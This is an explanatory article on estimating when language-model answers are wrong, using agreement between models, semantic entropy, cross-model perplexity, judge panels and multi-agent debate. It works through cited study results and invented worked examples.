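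Without that question, 97 unanimous errors remain, far more than if the models erred independently. Some of those are doubtful too. All four models said that Egyptian hieroglyphs run from right to left, which the database marks as wrong because the direction varied. Fukui accepts that specialists would need to recode the most error-prone features to settle how many of the 97 are real errors.

Fortuna and Bertalanič audited their answer key and flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly mislabelled. Removing those questions changed the models' average shared error per question by 5.3%, so errors in the key explain little of the correlation in that study. Because of such errors, published figures somewhat understate how far someone without an answer key can trust agreement between models.

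### Panels of judges

The same problem arises when models vote on whether another model's answer is right. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 16 small models of up to 14 billion parameters as judges. The judges marked solutions by two other models on eight benchmarks, giving 64,824 verdicts per configuration. The researchers then formed all ten possible three-judge juries from the five best judges.

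The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, Microsoft's Phi-4. The standard error of these figures is about 0.12 percentage points, so the 0.06-point difference could easily be chance. The worst jury scored only 88.82%. If the three judges in the best jury had made errors independently, their majority would have been right nearly 97% of the time.

Laddha and colleagues explain the shortfall with the formula for averages, adapted to votes. If each of K judges is wrong with probability ε and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the share of wrong votes is

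ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K.

If three judges are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is right 97.2% of the time. If they are instead all right or all wrong together in 80% of cases and independent in the rest (a correlation of 0.8), the majority is right only 91.4% of the time.

SLMJury is weaker evidence than its size suggests about checking answers when there is no answer key, because its judges saw the correct answer and had to tell whether a solution matched it. Two of the three judges in the best jury also came from the same model family, Phi-4. A more varied panel could do better, but Laddha and colleagues point out that building one requires knowing which errors each judge makes.

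Kim and colleagues studied models acting as judges without an answer key. They treated one model's answers on Helm as correct and graded the other models against them. This inflated the scores of less accurate models, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake. It also made the scores of more accurate models too low. The inflation was often worse for models from the judge's own developer, so a model used to check another from the same company will probably miss more errors than its accuracy suggests.

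### Making errors less alike

Raising the temperature is the easiest thing to try, but it does almost nothing to reduce shared errors. In the Fermi experiments, raising it from 0.4 to 1.0 more than quadrupled the spread of the answers but changed the error of a ten-answer average by about 1% at most.

Combining **different model families** helps more. Fortuna and Bertalanič combined five models of similar accuracy and cut the error by 6.6% compared with five answers from each model alone, but the mixture was not clearly better than its best member. None of the 4,928 mixtures of two to five models was significantly better than repeated answers from the most accurate model, gpt-oss-20b. Adding a weaker model introduces more errors as well as different ones.

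A majority vote has the same weakness. Kallem combined Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B on small samples from four benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, and trained a program on about 3,200 labelled questions to pick which model to trust. The program used features such as how similar the answers were and each model's earlier scores. It beat the best single model by 4.6 percentage points and the majority vote by 8.1, so the majority vote did 3.5 points worse than the best single model.

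Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, found that learned weights also helped with forecasts by newer models. He asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, for the probability that events would happen. His main test used 94 questions settled after every model's training data ended. He graded the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where 0 is perfect. The simple mean of the 15 models' forecasts scored 0.313, and weights learned from 160 earlier questions lowered this to 0.241.

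The weights tended to be larger for models whose errors were less correlated with the rest (a rank correlation of 0.48) and had almost no relation to accuracy (−0.08). Nine of the 15 weights were negative, so a higher probability from one of those models lowered the combined forecast. These results support the idea that a model is useful to a group when its errors differ from the others', although 15 models is a small sample for estimating a correlation.

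A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, which is better than the simple mean and barely worse than the learned weights, so the improvement is less impressive than it sounds. Douven also found that a formula using only Gemini Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.243. That formula can only produce probabilities between 27% and 73%, so some of its advantage over the mean probably comes from avoiding extreme probabilities.

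**Different representations** can make a single model's errors less alike. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models translate descriptions of programming tasks into formal logic. One task was to find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or return −1 if there is none. In 30 attempts, Qwen3.6-Flash gave the same faulty specification eight times, allowing −1 even when such a position existed. Only five attempts were correct, so a vote would have picked the faulty specification.

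The researchers instead built two small formal languages for each task. Both could express everything in a set of the model's earlier attempts, but a formula in one could not be translated into the other just by renaming its parts. The model wrote the specification separately in each language, and the system accepted a result only if a solver proved that a version in one language was equivalent to a version in the other.

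When the language changed, the share of same-meaning pairs among pairs of wrong specifications fell from 25.23% to 21.88% on HumanEval+, a set of short programming tasks, and from 10.07% to 5.72% on the harder LiveCodeBench. These are averages over GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6-Flash with and without extended reasoning. Most of the shared error on HumanEval+ remained, which makes sense if the model had misread the task before it wrote anything.

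The accepted specifications were still correct more often than those chosen by voting. For GPT-5.4 mini, 52.3% of them passed the tests on HumanEval+ and 50.4% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 41.7% and 27.7% for voting. But averaged over the three settings, the method accepted a specification for only 29.81% of the tasks on HumanEval+ and 8.76% on LiveCodeBench, while voting accepted one for 73.27% and 48.77%. Some of the gain must come from this selectiveness. A vote that also rejected weak majorities would have been a fairer comparison.

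Some rejections were informative. One task asked whether a word or any of its rotations appears inside another word, but its description didn't cover empty words. The model consistently answered "true" for that case in one language and "false" in the other, which exposed the gap. A person can try something similar by asking for one solution with an equation and another with a program that tries every value, then rereading the question if the two disagree.

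**Different tools and sources** help only if they address the step that goes wrong. In mathematics, where a program can verify a calculation, tool checks improved training on votes. On Fermi questions, Fortuna and Bertalanič had models list the factors of an estimate and let a program multiply them. The share of answers wrong by more than a factor of 100 rose from 51.5% to 66.9%, because the models had been choosing bad factors, which exact multiplication did not fix. A fixed list of reference values made the results worse again. The researchers did not test looking up the facts that each question needed, which seems the more promising use of a source.

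Douven's comparison with Manifold, a play-money prediction market, suggests how much outside information can add. Even the market prices from August 2025, when the newest models' training data ended, had about half the Brier score of the models' average. The traders could see news and one another's bets, which the models could not look up.

### Measuring shared error on a labelled sample

Someone who plans to use agreement regularly can find out how much it is worth. They need a set of questions with known answers, similar in subject and difficulty to the ones they will ask later. They put each question to both models separately and sort the results. Here is an invented sample of 200 questions:

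| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 134 | 26 |
| Model A wrong | 16 | 24, of which 15 with the same answer |

The models agree on 149 questions, and 15 of those answers are wrong. That is an error rate of about 10%, compared with 20% for model A alone. If the models had erred independently and picked among three wrong options at random, that rate would have been about 3%. Because there are so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 16%. The 15 shared errors are also worth rechecking, because some may be mistakes in the answer key.

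The person can use Tieman and Markou's measure to compare candidates for the second model. At least one of the two models is wrong on 66 questions, and they give the same wrong answer on 15 of those, or 22.7%. If models with these error rates, 20% and 25%, made errors independently, both would be wrong on 12.5% of the questions that at least one of them misses. If other models' wrong answers to these questions match 40% of the time, the expected share of matching wrong answers is 0.125 × 0.4, or 5%. The corrected measure is (0.227 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05), about 0.19. A candidate with a lower value and similar accuracy would be a better choice to pair with model A.

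Old public test questions make a poor sample, because the models may have seen the answers. In Douven's data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 70% of the questions settled before its training data ended and 44% of those settled later. The ranking of the 15 models changed considerably when he kept only the questions that none of them could have seen. Recent or private questions avoid this problem.

A sample of this size can show that agreement is unreliable, but not that shared errors are very rare. If n agreed answers contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the 95% confidence level. If the pharmacist checking doses wants fewer than one wrong answer in 1,000, she would need about 3,000 agreed answers without a mistake to establish that.

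## Using disagreement to flag likely errors

A labelled sample can show how often answers to one kind of question agree but are wrong. A new question has no label, but disagreement among the answers can still warn of an error, even when a vote would pick a wrong answer.

### What a flag catches

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. A user keeps these first answers and draws four more independent samples for each question. The five samples disagree on 120 of the 200 questions the model first got wrong and on 160 of the 800 it first got right.

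Flagging every disagreement catches 60% of the errors. It flags 280 answers, of which 43% are wrong. Of the 720 unflagged answers, 80 are wrong, an error rate of 11%, compared with 20% across all 1,000 answers.

The person can also flag only larger disagreements. This table continues the invented example, with a threshold on the size of the largest group of matching samples.

| Flag if the largest group has | Answers flagged | Errors caught | Flags that are real errors | Unflagged answers that are wrong |
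|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four samples or fewer | 280 | 60% | 43% | 11% |
| Three or fewer | 140 | 40% | 57% | 14% |
| Two or fewer | 55 | 20% | 73% | 17% |

A stricter rule wastes less effort on checking right answers but misses more errors. Even the loosest rule misses the 80 wrong answers on which all the samples agreed.

The best threshold depends on how serious a mistake would be. Exactly four samples matched in 140 cases, and 40 of those answers were wrong, or one in 3.5. If a further check always finds the error, checking this group is worthwhile when preventing one mistake is worth more than 3.5 checks. One in nine of the unanimous answers was also wrong, so a pharmacist checking doses should check those too.

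When a model makes fewer errors, a larger share of the flags are false. Suppose only 50 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, and the rule still flags 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. Then only 30 of its 220 flags (14%) mark real errors, even though the rule separates right from wrong answers as well as before.

The AUROC in the original example is 0.72, a useful reference point for the results below, many of which lie between 0.6 and 0.8. A signal in that range can make a set of answers much safer but still miss many of the errors.

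### Grouping answers by meaning

Vote entropy, like a plain vote count, is unreliable when wording varies, because it treats "Paris" and "France's capital Paris" as different answers. *Semantic entropy* avoids this by grouping answers by meaning before measuring their spread.

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers per question at a temperature of 1, plus one at 0.1 as the answer to be tested. They grouped two answers together if a language model judged that each implied the other. They also gave this model the question, because the word "Paris" implies nothing about capitals by itself.

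The last step is to calculate the entropy of the groups,

SE = −Σ P(c) log P(c),

where P(c) is the probability of group c. Farquhar and colleagues estimated it by adding up the probabilities that the model gave to the answers in the group, after adjusting for length and rescaling so that the groups sum to 1. Many users can't see those probabilities. They can use each group's share of the samples instead, which worked about as well and amounts to vote entropy on meanings. If ten samples fall into groups of six, three and one, the semantic entropy is 1.30 bits.

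The experiments used models from 2023, including Llama 2 and Falcon. Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy based on exact wording. A third method, which showed the model its sampled answers and asked whether the main one was true, had a mean AUROC of 0.698.

Semantic entropy is designed to detect what Farquhar and colleagues call *confabulations*, which are wrong answers that vary from one random sample to the next. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. They exclude mistakes that a model makes consistently because it learned them from its training data.

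### Checking a long text claim by claim

Two biographies of the same person can differ throughout without contradicting each other if one covers her family and the other her career. A single entropy for the whole text would therefore be nearly meaningless.

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, compares a text with other texts the same model writes for the same prompt. A detail that recurs in most of the samples is more likely to be something the model learned, while a detail that appears only once may be invented. *SelfCheck-Eval* includes a simple version of this idea that counts words. It estimates each word's probability from its frequency in the samples, pools words with very similar meanings, and scores the original text by how improbable its words are. An invented name would raise the score, but a sentence that credited two scientists with each other's discoveries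 probably would not, since all its words would be common in the samples.

Farquhar and colleagues instead had a program split each text into factual claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim might answer. The original model answered each question three more times, and the program calculated the semantic entropy of those answers together with the claim. A claim's score was the average entropy across its questions. Asking specific questions keeps the new answers on the claim's subject, which regenerating the sentence would not do.

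In a test on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people, this method distinguished false claims from true ones better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. The test was small and the model is old, but anyone can follow the same procedure by hand for the few claims in a text that matter most.

### Comparing a second model's answers

Disagreement with a second model can signal an error in the same way. In the invented sample of 200 questions at the end of the previous section, model B repeated 15 of model A's 40 wrong answers. Flagging every disagreement would catch the other 25 errors (62.5% of the 40) but also wrongly flag 26 of model A's 160 right answers.

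If a person draws several samples from each model, they can separate the disagreement within models from the disagreement between them. Let pᵢ be the distribution of model i's answers over groups of meanings, and p̄ the average of these distributions. Then

H(p̄) = average of H(pᵢ) + average of D(pᵢ‖p̄),

where H is entropy and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) uses this split for programs, and *CoE* (2026) proposes similar terms for groups of language models.

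Suppose all five samples from one model date an event to 1941 and all five from another date it to 1942. Each model's entropy is zero, but the combined entropy is 1 bit, all of it from disagreement between the models. If all ten samples give 1942, the combined entropy is zero whether or not 1942 is right.

In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) used a version that scores how similar pairs of answers are in meaning, without grouping them. A model's own uncertainty is 1 minus the average similarity among its answers. Its total uncertainty is 1 minus the average similarity between its answers and those from several models. The cross-model term is the total uncertainty minus the model's own. If a model's answers average 0.95 similarity to one another but only 0.40 to the other models' answers, its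 own uncertainty is 0.05, its total uncertainty is 0.60, and the cross-model term is 0.55.

The comparison used ten answers in each case, either two from each of five models or ten from one model. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. Total uncertainty had a higher average AUROC than the single model's own uncertainty on all ten tasks, with the largest gain, 0.15, on HotpotQA. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, using total uncertainty raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it raised the AUROC from 0.53 to 0.58, which is still close to chance.

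The effect on accuracy was smaller than these gains might suggest. On HotpotQA, when the 20% of answers with the highest total uncertainty were rejected, the models were right on 69.2% of the rest, compared with 66.2% when the models' own uncertainty was used instead. On TruthfulQA, total uncertainty did worse, with 73% of the remaining answers correct compared with 75%. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute its weak results on that benchmark to the variety of acceptable answers. Another reason may be that TruthfulQA tests popular misconceptions, which models tend to share.

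### Scoring an answer with another model's probabilities

The second model doesn't have to write an answer at all. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have it read the question and the first model's answer in a single pass. At each token of the answer, they record the probability that the second model gives to that token. If the answer has T tokens, *cross-model perplexity* is

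CMP = exp(−(1/T) Σ log pᵥ(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)),

where x is the question, yₜ is token t of the answer, y₍<t₎ is the part of the answer before it, and pᵥ is the second model's probability. This is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If a three-token answer gets probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, its perplexity is 1.26. Replacing the last probability with 0.01 raises the perplexity to 5.18. One improbable token, such as a wrong year, can therefore be enough to flag a short answer.

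The same pass yields *cross-model entropy*, the average entropy of the second model's predictions at those positions. It measures how widely the second model spreads its probability over possible tokens, regardless of which token the answer contains. If the second model puts nearly all its probability on 1941 and the answer contains 1942, perplexity is high and entropy is low.

Gorbett and Jana tested seven models with up to 8 billion parameters, and the second model was more accurate in nearly every pair. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, cross-model perplexity had a mean AUROC of 0.73 over 15 pairs, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own token entropy. The difference was largest when Qwen2.5-7B checked OLMo-7B. Cross-model perplexity had an AUROC of 0.90 for that pair, while OLMo's own entropy had 0.50, which is no better than chance at identifying its wrong answers.

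Cross-model perplexity failed on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, when Qwen2.5-7B checked Mistral-7B. With a relevant passage supplied, the models were right 65% and 64% of the time. Cross-model perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42, which is below chance and means that right answers tended to have higher perplexity than wrong ones. Mistral's own entropy reached 0.85. Gorbett and Jana attribute the failure to shared gaps in knowledge, but such gaps should move the AUROC toward 0.5, not below it. The cause may be wording, because unusual phrasing raises perplexity even when the answer is right.

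The next table gives mean AUROCs from the same study for pairs in which the second model was more than five percentage points more accurate than the first.

| Test | First model's token entropy | Cross-model perplexity | Cross-model entropy | Second model's answer differs | Semantic entropy, ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| TriviaQA with a passage | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
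| TriviaQA without a passage | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| GSM8K | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

Gorbett and Jana say that the methods with higher scores must generate further answers, which takes ten to a hundred times more computation per question. That is true of long answers, but an MMLU answer is a single letter, so generating one takes about as much computation as reading one. Reading saves the most computation on GSM8K's worked solutions, but there perplexity scored only 0.62, compared with 0.90 for comparing final answers. Generating more text doesn't guarantee a better signal, since semantic entropy did worse than perplexity on MMLU. The signals that only require reading an answer look most useful for screening many short factual answers before a check that takes more computation.

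The AUROC of 0.90 on GSM8K is partly due to second models that were far better at arithmetic. When Qwen2.5-7B, which was right 90% of the time, checked a Llama model that was right 37% of the time, comparing answers gave an AUROC of 0.985. Someone with access to both would do better to use Qwen's answer. But the comparison also worked for pairs closer in accuracy, with an AUROC of 0.92 when Qwen checked OLMo, which was right 84% of the time.

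A stronger second model isn't always necessary. On MMLU, the gap in accuracy between the models barely correlated with how well cross-model perplexity worked (0.12). Recall and reading matter more on TriviaQA, with or without a passage, and Gorbett and Jana report a correlation of 0.63 there. A person checking obscure facts should therefore look for a second model that is likely to know them.

### Errors that raise no flag

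*Semantic Energy* (2025) illustrates the most serious failure with an example in which a model gave the same wrong answer to a question five times. The semantic entropy was zero, as it would have been if all five answers had been correct.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted an error as self-consistent if 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 all meant the same as the model's default wrong answer. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Resampling therefore catches a smaller share of errors as models get larger.

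Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors. The low scores follow partly from the definition, because the researchers selected self-consistent errors for showing no disagreement. A right answer with even a little variation has higher entropy than these errors, which can push the AUROC below 0.5. Still, the comparison shows that an average AUROC over both kinds of error can hide poor detection of the self-consistent ones.

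*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) finds that 10% to 40% of the false answers it studied had certainty above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. It focuses on cases where the model could give the right answer under another prompt, so missing knowledge is not always the cause. Disagreement misses more of these errors when answers are sampled at a lower temperature. *HACK* (2025) reports more high-certainty false answers from Mistral models at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1.

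Other models can expose some of these errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This figure is not directly comparable with the much higher rates of shared error in the previous section, because those rates covered only questions that both models got wrong, and most came from multiple-choice tests. The 9.6% also leaves out cases where Llama gave the same wrong answer in some samples but not all.

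Tan and colleagues instead trained one small classifier to recognize errors from the internal activations of the model that wrote the answer, and another to recognize them from the activations of a second model reading it. Combining the two raised the AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors in science questions from 0.75 to 0.82, even though the classifiers were trained on trivia questions. The method requires labelled training data and access to both models' internals, which rules it out for most users.

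Hamidieh and colleagues found a similar benefit using only written answers. Among the 5% of answers with the least variation within a model, different models disagreed more on wrong answers than on right ones. As a model's own variation increased, disagreement between models became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Methods that consult a second model only when the first one's samples disagree therefore miss the unanimous errors that a second model is most useful for finding.

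The newest commercial models in these experiments date from the first half of 2025. The share of repeated errors may be different for 2026 frontier models, but newer models still make such errors. GPT-5.2 gave the same wrong answer to the car wash question ten times.

### Disagreement without an error

Samples can also disagree because the question is ambiguous. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, give the example "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?" Both "dyslexia" and "anagram" are accepted answers, because the question could be about a learning disability or a word puzzle. A split between these two answers is weak evidence of whether the model knows either term.

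Ambiguous questions are common. According to Staliūnaitė and colleagues, they make up over half of the real search queries in one dataset and about 16% of the questions in TriviaQA, which is supposed to have one answer per question. In their experiments, the error rate rose clearly with semantic entropy for unambiguous questions but changed much less for ambiguous ones. They also cite a proof by Tomov and colleagues that consistency measures are guaranteed to track a model's lack of knowledge only when the question leaves no uncertainty about the answer.

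A clear question can also have several right answers. "Name an animal that lives in the desert" should produce varied samples from a model that knows many desert animals. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Don't You Know?* with 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single right answer, one that accepted any of several, and one too vague to answer without clarification.

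They scored each signal by how much accuracy improved as they rejected the most uncertain answers, on a scale where 0 is random rejection and 1 is perfect rejection. Averaged over five models, including GPT-4.1, semantic entropy scored 0.589 on the questions with one right answer and 0.429 on those with several. It scored 0.444 when they mixed the vague questions with the single-answer ones. All 16 signals scored lower in both cases. The score for the model's stated confidence fell furthest on questions with several right answers, from 0.611 to 0.262.

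Checking for disagreement can also miss errors on vague questions. Goloburda and colleagues counted any specific answer to a vague question as wrong, since the model should have asked for clarification. If every sample makes the same guess about what the question means, the samples agree and the check doesn't flag the error.

A person can often find the cause of a split by reading the answers. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses another model to classify the cause as an unclear question, a gap in the first model's knowledge, or both. When the researchers clarified the questions labelled ambiguous, the spread of answers fell sharply, so asking a clearer question and sampling again is a sensible response to a flag. Measures of spread are a poor substitute for reading the answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that the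 AUROC of such measures for identifying ambiguous questions was mostly between 0.5 and 0.6.

Other false alarms come from processing the answers. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998. The grouping step treated these as different answers and raised a false alarm, although for most purposes the year would have been enough. Extracting the final answer from each response can cause the same problem. A program that takes the last number will read 45 from "The journey takes 45 minutes" and 2 from "The journey takes 45 minutes, with 2 stops".

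A high temperature can create disagreement by itself. Suppose the answer is a single token, and at a temperature of 1 a model gives the right one a probability of 90% and a wrong one 10%. Three samples will disagree 27% of the time. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities become 75% and 25%, and three samples disagree 56% of the time, although the model hasn't changed. At 0.5, they disagree about 4% of the time. A disagreement threshold chosen at one temperature therefore doesn't carry over to another.

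### When disagreement is informative

Disagreement is most useful when the answers are independent, wrong answers scatter, and the question has one well-defined right answer.

Independence is easy to lose by accident. If someone asks a second model "Another assistant says 1942, is that right?", the prompt contains the first answer, so the second model's answer is no longer an independent sample.

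How far errors scatter depends on the form of the question. If a model doesn't know when a treaty was signed and picks at random among 20 plausible years, three samples will all match only once in 400 tries. If the question is whether the treaty came before 1900 and the model guesses yes or no at random, three samples will all match a quarter of the time, and half of those unanimous answers will be wrong. So it is better to ask for the year and work out the yes or no from that. This helps when the model is guessing, but not when it has learned a false date.

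Hamidieh and colleagues found that cross-model disagreement was most informative on tasks where the models usually gave the same right answer, such as translating from German, and least informative on news summaries, which can differ a great deal and all be acceptable. When an answer is open-ended, a person can check a narrower claim instead. For example, if samples name different desert animals, the person can't tell from that disagreement whether "camel" was a good answer. But "Do camels live in deserts?" has one right answer, so disagreement on it would be a reason to look further.

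## Letting models read one another's answers and revise

Once a model has seen another model's answer, its own answer is no longer an independent sample. In multi-agent debate, models read one another's answers anyway, because better reasoning may help a model notice its mistake, as apparently happened with Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 on the car wash question. Whether debate is worthwhile depends on how often revision improves the answers and how accurate a vote would have been without discussion.

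### The procedure and its settings

Each copy of a model, or *agent*, answers alone, reads the other agents' answers and reasoning alongside its own, and then revises. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* uses the prompt wording of Du and colleagues, which presents the others' reasoning "as additional advice". After a fixed number of rounds, usually two or three, the most common answer becomes the final answer.

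Most experiments use between two and ten agents. Three agents with two rounds of revision write nine answers to one question, compared with three for a plain vote. Each agent also receives every other agent's reasoning in every round, which is a lot of text to read. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, reduced the amount of text by cutting each agent's reasoning to 140 tokens before passing it on with the agent's final answer and stated confidence.

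Choi and colleagues compared three arrangements that differ in which answers each agent reads. In *decentralized* debate, every agent reads all the answers. In *sparse* debate, each agent reads only some of them, which saves computation. In *centralized* debate, one agent reads all the answers and writes the updated answer for the group.

The agents can be copies of one model, copies with different roles in their instructions (such as "doctor" and "programmer"), or different models. The group can also decide by a rule other than a simple vote, such as continuing until all the agents agree.

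### Debate compared with a vote

A debate that starts with five answers and ends in a vote should usually beat a single answer even if the discussion has no effect. To measure what the discussion adds, Choi and colleagues counted the votes of five agents before any discussion and again after two, three and five rounds. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks.

| Model | One answer | Best debate setting | Vote without debate |
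|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

The comparison is biased toward debate, because the middle column shows the best of nine settings, chosen after the results were known. Voting still did better on average for both models.

For Qwen, the vote's lead over debate comes entirely from arithmetic, where the vote was right 99% of the time and the debates between 43% and 84%. Without arithmetic, the best debate setting averages 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. At least one debate setting beat the vote on five of Qwen's seven benchmarks: professional medicine, formal logic, HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a text), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and HH-RLHF (predicting which of two responses people preferred). For Llama, debate beat the vote only on formal logic and HH-RLHF, and even without arithmetic the vote leads by about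 two points on average.

Some of these wins are small. The formal logic test has 126 questions, and debate's lead there is two questions for Qwen and one for Llama. With nine settings to choose from, one of them will often beat the vote by luck.

The vote also needed far fewer answers per question, five compared with 15 for a decentralized debate with two rounds of revision. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, gave both methods the same number of answers. They repeated the original experiment by Du and colleagues with GPT-3.5, but on all 1,319 test problems in GSM8K instead of 100. A vote of three independent samples was right 82.5% of the time, and adding six more samples raised this to 88.2%. A debate in which three agents wrote nine answers in total was right 83.0% of the time. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but more of the later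 studies should have copied this design.

*If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) made a broader comparison, testing five debate methods on 36 combinations of nine benchmarks and four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The main baseline was a single answer from a model told to think step by step. No method was significantly better than this baseline in more than five of the 36 combinations, and the method of Du and colleagues was significantly worse in 15. Self-consistency was even harder to beat. With GPT-4o-mini, it outscored all five debate methods on five of the seven benchmarks where voting was possible.

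Prompts explain part of this result. GPT-4o-mini scored 65.3% on MMLU when asked for an answer directly, 74.7% using Du and colleagues' debate method, and 80.7% with a single step-by-step answer. The debate prompts had no instruction to think step by step, and adding one improved the debates. Whether debate appears to help can therefore depend on how well the single model used for comparison was prompted.

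Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) report more favorable results for debate in *M3MAD-Bench*. On seven text benchmarks, Du and colleagues' debate method averaged 0.5 to 1.3 points more than a vote of five samples for four of the five models, and 0.2 points less for the other. The debates used at least six answers per question, so the advantage may disappear if the vote uses as many. But the number of answers can't explain why the results differed by subject. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, debate beat the vote for all five models, while on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, the vote beat debate for all five. Choi and colleagues also found that debate helped Qwen with professional medicine, where voting had gained little. One possible reason is that a model can use a medical fact it reads in another agent's answer, whereas voting can only remove random errors.

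### Discussion as drawing from an urn

Choi and colleagues explain why discussion adds so little by modelling each agent's belief as an urn of coloured balls. Suppose an agent's urn contains three red balls for the right answer and two blue balls for a wrong one. The agent answers by drawing a ball at random and putting it back, so it is right 60% of the time. When it reads another agent's answer, it adds a ball of the matching colour.

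If the other agent is also right 60% of the time, the reader adds a red ball with a probability of 0.6, which makes four of its six balls red. With a probability of 0.4 it adds a blue ball, and three of six are red. The expected share of red balls is

0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6,

the same as before. Any one agent's belief goes up or down, but the average over many debates stays where it was. A sequence whose expected next value equals its current value is called a *martingale*.

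The same thing happens with any number of balls. Let an urn hold A balls, with a share p of them red, and let the agent read n answers that are each right with probability q. The expected share of red balls afterwards is

(pA + nq) / (A + n),

which equals p whenever q = p. Theorem 2 of Choi and colleagues states this result: an agent's expected belief in the right answer doesn't change if the agents it reads have, on average, the same belief. Identical copies that all read the same answers meet this condition in every round, because their urns always match.

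Agents of unequal ability don't meet this condition. Suppose three agents have ten balls each, one is right 80% of the time and the other two 50%, and each reads the other two's answers. By the formula, the strong agent's expected accuracy falls to 75% and each weak agent's rises to 52.5%. The group's average stays at 60%.

The model assumes that each answer counts as one ball to its reader, whatever reasoning comes with it. A careful proof has the same effect as a blunder, although debate is supposed to work by letting good arguments count for more. On the car wash question, the remark that the car has to be there should count as several balls, and the remark that walking saves fuel should count as none. Accuracy would rise from round to round if right answers generally came with more convincing reasoning, and fall if wrong answers did. The theorem therefore describes a discussion in which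 arguments have no effect beyond the answers they support, and only experiments can show whether real discussions are like that.

Choi and colleagues measured the average accuracy of five agents after each round and found it roughly flat, as the model predicts. The arithmetic results are hard to reconcile with this. A single Qwen answer was right 81% of the time, but the vote after three rounds of decentralized debate was right only 67%. This suggests that reading the other answers made the individual agents less accurate.

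### When a round of revision raises accuracy

A simple condition covers every case, whether or not arguments carry weight. Let a be the share of answers that are right before a round. Let the recovery rate r be the share of wrong answers that become right, and the loss rate l the share of right answers that become wrong. Accuracy after the round is

a − al + (1 − a)r,

so the round helps only if (1 − a)r is greater than al.

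For revision to raise accuracy, a model that starts at 50% only has to be more likely to correct a wrong answer than to abandon a right one. At 80%, it has four right answers for every wrong one, so correcting a wrong answer must be more than four times as likely as abandoning a right one. At 95%, it must be more than 19 times as likely. Stronger models therefore need to be much more selective about changing their answers.

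Revision can lower accuracy even when a model sees only its own answers. In 2023, Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to review and revise its answers to GSM8K problems, and its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. Because it began with about 21 right answers for every wrong one, it would have had to fix wrong answers at about 21 times the rate it spoiled right ones to maintain its accuracy in the first round.

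Bertalanič and Fortuna measured both rates in debates among ten copies of a small model. They used GSM-Hard, which puts larger and stranger numbers into grade-school word problems, and MMLU-Hard, a selection of questions on subjects such as college physics and formal logic. The last column of the table is r/(r + l), the accuracy at which recoveries and losses would cancel out.

| Model and test | Recovery rate | Loss rate | Break-even accuracy |
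|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 18.8% | 6.9% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 18.9% | 12.9% | 59% |
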